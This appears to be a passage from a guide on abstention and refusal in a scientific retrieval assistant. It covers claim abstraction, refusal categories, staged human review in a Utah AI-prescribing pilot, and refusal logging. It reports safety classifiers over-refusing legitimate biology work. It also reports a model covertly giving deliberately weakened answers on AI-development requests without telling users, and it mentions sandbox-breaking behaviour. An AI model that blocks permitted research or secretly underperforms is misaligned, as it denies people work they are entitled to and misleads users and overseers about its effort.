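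The researchers tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and on 76 questions from LongFact, which covers subjects such as astronomy and biology. The table compares selective abstraction with deleting the doubtful claims. It gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, where lower is better.

| Model | Biographies: deleting | Biographies: abstracting | LongFact: deleting | LongFact: abstracting |
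|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstracting doubtful claims did better than deleting them in all ten comparisons. An alternative that needs less computation is to tell the model, in its prompt, to be only as specific as it is sure. At the same level of retained information, this gave an error rate 12 percentage points higher than selective abstraction on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. Compared with the closest competing method, which let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely instead of in a series of steps, selective abstraction reduced the area by a further 7% to 8% on average.

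Goren and colleagues also give a way to choose the threshold. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest threshold at which the version the program keeps is correct. Suppose seven of ten claims are right from the start, so their lowest threshold is 0, and the other three need 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 makes nine of the ten correct, which suits a target error rate of about 10%. In repeated trials, the error rate was close to the target, with some variation.

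The method depends on the model's own confidence, so a wrong claim with high confidence stays in the answer unchanged. The researchers found that asking the model to state its confidence worked better than using token probabilities. But stated confidence did poorly in the earlier trivia test of Llama 3.3 70B, so the builder should check it on graded electrolyte claims. Human and automatic judges generally preferred the abstracted answers to the originals, though the margin varied by model.

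How useful a broader claim is to a chemist depends on what they plan to do next. "Between 1% and 5%" is enough to plan a series of test cells, but someone mixing a single batch still has to pick a number. Broader claims don't help with the made-up additive, because "a small amount of fluoroxaline carbonate works best" still implies that the compound exists.

### Lack of evidence and risk of harm

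An assistant may also refuse because an answer could do harm, even if correct. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues set out the combinations in a four-way table. The examples here are for the electrolyte assistant.

| | Policy allows an answer | Policy forbids an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge base supports an answer | Answer from the documents. Example: the in-scope question | Refuse. Example: how to make a battery pack catch fire on a plane, which papers on battery safety might help to answer |
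| The knowledge base doesn't support an answer | Abstain or redirect the user. Example: the sodium question | Abstain, and perhaps flag the question. Example: the dose question, if the builder has ruled out medical advice |

The bottom left cell is stricter than a strong model needs. In the same study, answers to out-of-scope COVID-19 questions were about as correct as the other answers, so a flagged answer from outside the collection may serve the user better than no answer.

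The two kinds of refusal have different remedies. Adding sodium papers to the collection could make the sodium question answerable, but more papers on battery fires wouldn't make the plane question acceptable. Checking who is asking may justify lifting a restriction on harmful material, but it can't make the assistant more competent. If both reasons apply, the reply should give the policy reason. Otherwise the user may find the missing papers and expect an answer.

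Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations with a beneficial use in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and that an older model, Opus 5, answers them instead. Fable therefore blocks a question about a virus because of its safeguards rather than a lack of ability, and Mythos may answer the same question well.

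Handing a question to a weaker model makes sense only when the assistant is restricted from answering because the answer could cause harm. If the assistant lacks the evidence or skill to answer, a weaker model will probably do worse.

This arrangement could affect the electrolyte assistant too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists chemistry among the fields in which the model's abilities could be misused. A question about the toxic gas that a common lithium salt gives off in damp air might trigger a safeguard, even if the chemist only wants to know how much ventilation to install. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. They should also record which model produced each answer, because a threshold calibrated on Fable's answers may not suit those from Opus.

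### Over-refusal on legitimate biology

Safeguards against harm can block much ordinary science. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the first version of Fable 5 in June. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Harmless and harmful biology requests can be hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

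Classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect certain requests and outputs, do the blocking. Anthropic kept a safety margin around the dangerous material, so the classifiers also block requests that are very likely harmless. In August it rewrote the rules for what to block, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model, and the company acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by a further 40% or so between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust.

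If the safeguards did remain as strong, most of the blocks that disappeared must have been false alarms. But a count of blocks can't show how many false alarms remain. To estimate that number, biologists would have to review a sample of blocked questions and mark the harmless ones.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards at launch triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure covered all users, most of whom presumably never asked about biology, but a biologist would have been blocked almost every time. The builder of the electrolyte assistant should therefore calculate the refusal rate separately for each group of users and each subject, because an assistant with an overall rate of 3% might still refuse nearly everyone who works on solvent safety.

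### Telling the user which reason applies

Users of Fable 5 saw a notice when its biology or cybersecurity restrictions switched them to another model. A third restriction covered work to build advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable at first gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within hours of the launch, researchers accused the company of sabotage. Anthropic then apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible.

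A weakened answer is especially harmful in research because the user takes it for the model's best effort. A chemist who got poor advice on a synthesis might conclude that the route doesn't work and abandon it. If the model openly refuses, the chemist can ask a colleague instead.

Knowing the reason also helps the user decide what to do next. If the collection lacks the evidence, they can supply a paper or rephrase the question. If a policy forbids the answer, rephrasing won't help, but they may be able to apply for access.

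A detailed explanation of a refusal could help somebody with bad intentions rephrase the request so that it gets through. The reply can name the category, such as "dangerous chemical reactions", without revealing which words or score triggered the block. When the assistant declines because it lacks evidence, there is no reason to hide what it searched.

### How readily to refuse

One view is that a scientific assistant should refuse whenever it is seriously uncertain, because a wrong claim does more harm than a refusal, which leaves the chemist no worse informed than before. A wrong conductivity value can ruin experiments, and it can also get into a paper and from there into the collection that the assistant searches.

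The opposing view is that research questions are new by nature, so an assistant that refuses unfamiliar questions will refuse the ones that matter most to a researcher. After a refusal, the researcher may also take the question to a general chatbot that has none of the assistant's checks.

The best evidence for the second view comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and each final answer was easy to check but hard to guess. The agents worked alone, once with web search and once without. In the last column of the table, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including a missing answer, loses 3.

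| Agent's model | Right with web search, of 50 | Right without, of 50 | Points with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | −42 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | −66 |

The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong than they did in the final count. On rechecking, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. A checker that rejected every answer that disagreed with an expert would have rejected these too.

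The same table supports the cautious view for the three weaker models, which would have done better by never answering. Some of their mistakes are typical of near OOD questions. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini and GLM, with web search, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. An electrolyte assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it applied a formula it found for lithium salts unchanged to sodium salts.

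How readily a system should refuse therefore depends on its model. The builder should revisit the decision with each upgrade, because a refusal gate that prevented many errors with the old model may mostly block correct answers with the new one.

The physics result provides less evidence about recognising unanswerable questions, because every problem in the set had an answer. Without web search, Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both when it could search, which is a good reason to search before refusing.

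The problems were also calculations that follow from known theory. A strong enough model can work out an unpublished result of that kind, but it cannot deduce the cycle life that a group measured last month. The assistant can therefore be fairly bold in answering questions by calculation, provided it shows the steps, but it should insist on a source for anything that somebody had to measure. Novelty alone is a poor reason to refuse either kind of question.

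### Utah's limits on AI prescribing

A medical pilot in Utah is a public example of these choices, with written limits. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The system can choose from only eight medicines, all creams, gels or other skin treatments.

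The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists hard stops, which are conditions that require the system to block a patient or pass the case to a person. They include being under 18, pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne and known reasons to avoid a drug. These rules work like a handwritten applicability domain. They need no OOD score, and a doctor can read them and object to any of them.

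Physicians check the prescriptions in three stages:

| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out |
| Next 400 | Every week, after the prescriptions have gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

According to the office, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A pilot can apply to leave that stage only if the physicians agree with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no hard stops across hundreds of cases. A serious adverse event returns the pilot to full review.

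These conditions are sensible, but they can't exclude every problem. If 25 of the first 500 patients had a condition that should stop the system, and it stopped for all 25, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. In the last stage, if the system issued five bad prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including even one. The office also requires an immediate review of every reported adverse event, which helps with errors that patients notice.

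An earlier Utah pilot shows why the counting matters. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Its agreement originally allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, which could nearly all have been for one type of drug. The office changed this to 250 in each group of medicines. The evidence the company gave regulators had a similar gap. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases, a different task from routine renewals for chronic conditions.

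John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, criticised the pilots. He told reporters that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine alone and doubted that they could meet the standards required of people. Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Each Utah agreement covers one named company, one product and one defined set of tasks, so a company that wants to extend its system to new conditions can't rely on its existing permission. The agreements apply only to state rules. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the US Food and Drug Administration took no position on the Doctronic pilot and regarded it as outside its remit.

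The office also requires companies to count referring a case to a person as correct behavior by the system, and it writes the agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases. A builder who judges a scientific assistant only by the share of questions it answers creates an incentive to refer fewer questions to people.

The electrolyte assistant could adopt the staged review when it expands to sodium batteries. A chemist would approve the first 100 sodium answers before users see them, review the next 400 in weekly batches, and then check a monthly sample. Sodium answers should be counted separately, because a good record on lithium is weak evidence that they will be correct.

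### A refusal message and what to record

A useful refusal gives the reason, what the system searched and what the user can do next. For the made-up additive, it might read:

> "Fluoroxaline carbonate" does not appear in the chemical database or in any paper in this collection, so I have no basis for recommending a concentration. The collection closed on 30 June 2026, so a newer compound could be missing. The closest name is fluoroethylene carbonate, a common additive. Did you mean that? If so, I can give the concentrations that papers report. If not, could you send a structure or a reference?

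A refusal on policy grounds should be just as clear about its reason:

> This assistant doesn't give medical advice, including doses. This rule is about the assistant's purpose and applies whatever the collection contains. A pharmacist or doctor can answer your question. If you think the rule doesn't apply to your question, you can choose "request a review".

Utah requires its pilot programs to report hard stops, cases passed to a person, complaints and agreement with physicians. The electrolyte assistant's record of each refusal, flag or handover could contain the following.

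| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The question, the date and the type of user | Finding groups that the assistant refuses too often |
| The reason: missing evidence, policy or both | Keeping the two refusal rates separate |
| The check that fired, its score and the threshold | Recalibrating the check |
| Versions of the model, the collection and the embedding model | Tracing a sudden change to an update |
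| The passages retrieved and the names looked up | Finding gaps in the collection |
| The reply, and which model wrote it | Spotting fallbacks to another model |
| What the user did next | Finding refusals that only led to rephrasing |
| A chemist's later verdict, for a random sample | Measuring how many refusals were mistakes |

For the last item, a chemist could grade answers to 50 refused questions a month, as in the competence check for a gate. If 20 of the answers are right, about 40% of those refusals were unnecessary, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Policy refusals need a separate review, because a correct answer doesn't show that refusing was a mistake.

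Chemists' questions can reveal unpublished research, so the builder should limit who can read these records and delete the full text after a fixed period, such as a year, but can keep the counts.
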